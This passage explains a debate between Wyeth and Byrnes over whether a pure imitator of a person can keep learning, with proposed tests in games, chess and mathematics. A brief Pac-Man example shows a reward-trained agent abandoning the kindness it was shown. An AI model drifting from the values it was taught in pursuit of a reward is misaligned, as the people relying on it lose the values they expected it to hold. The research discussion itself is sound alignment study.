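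Wyeth accepts this argument but notes that the difference disappears if the person's next action is almost certain, because a single simulation then gives the answer. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity, which make the next action much easier to predict. As training proceeds, the developer would supply older and older recordings, so that the imitator has to work out the decision instead of reading it from the recordings. Wyeth also advises training the imitator from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much smarter than the person.

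Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) makes a similar proposal for the near future, in which a personal language model tries to emulate its user's values and keeps updating as it learns more about them. This proposal builds on existing large models, which Wyeth's plan avoids.

Wyeth expects pure imitation to be less capable than a large model further trained with reinforcement learning, probably by a growing margin. Steven Byrnes thinks the gap would be much larger. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that an imitator can copy what a person knows but not how that person keeps learning over the years. A language model may be good at imitating a person, Joe, as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least in a way that would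 carry over to developing a whole new field.

People learn through lasting changes in their brains, and a reinforcement learner learns by changing its network's parameters. Developers usually freeze an imitator's parameters after training, so the imitator would have to reproduce millions of such changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes considers this hopeless in practice.

Several commenters disagreed. One suggested that a language model could write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes replied that the model would understand notes on an unfamiliar subject no better than a textbook on it. Another commenter attributed the problem to transformers, the networks behind most language models. They have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another before the model produces its next word. If that is the main obstacle, a different kind of network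 might imitate long-term learning.

A developer could add a separate learning method to the imitator, but Byrnes points out that the result would no longer be a pure imitator. Suppose an agent learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, then continues to learn with the score as its reward. It will soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth has in mind an agent that is trained only to imitate people, but does so well enough to learn new things as they do. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if the developer already had a family of learning methods that included the human one, and training only had to find it.

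Even a very faithful imitator would eventually have no examples to follow. Wyeth grants that imitating someone for a thousand years might be hard, since nobody has lived that long and it is unclear what the right behaviour would be.

### Tests of the disagreement

Byrnes describes a test using a simple video game. Researchers would record a reinforcement learner as it improves, but stop well before it reaches its best performance. They would then train an imitator on the recording, freeze its parameters and let it keep playing. The imitator would have learned how to learn if it improved far beyond anything in the recording, as the original learner would have done, but only how to play the game if it levelled off near the best recorded play.

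A commenter on Byrnes's post thought an existing experiment had shown such an improvement, but later admitted misreading a graph. The imitator had probably seen recordings of its teacher's later, better play. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to the 100th. This supports Wyeth only modestly, because the method is far simpler than human learning.

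Byrnes also asked Wyeth about a chess version. An imitator would receive the history of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and would have to keep improving to 3500 on its own. Wyeth agreed that a present-day network would fail, but expected a future imitator to succeed if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

In a third test, researchers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then give it textbooks on the subject and ask questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes firmly predicts that the model would fail however long it reasoned, whereas a person could succeed after weeks or months of study. If a model trained only by imitation succeeded, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. The achievements of current commercial models don't settle the question,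 because developers also train them with rewards.

None of these tests would show whether an imitator that kept learning would also keep its demonstrator's values. Researchers could test this by giving a person and an imitator of that person the same unfamiliar problems over increasingly long periods, then comparing their decisions as well as their discoveries. If the two came to disagree more and more about which actions are acceptable, that would count against Wyeth's plan, even if the imitator made excellent progress.

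Some researchers expect a general solution to continual learning soon. For example, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Whether a solution supports Wyeth depends on how it works. If the system learns by predicting what a person would conclude, Cohen and Hutter's argument might still apply to it. If it learns from rewards, it belongs with the long-term planning agents that they want regulators to restrict.
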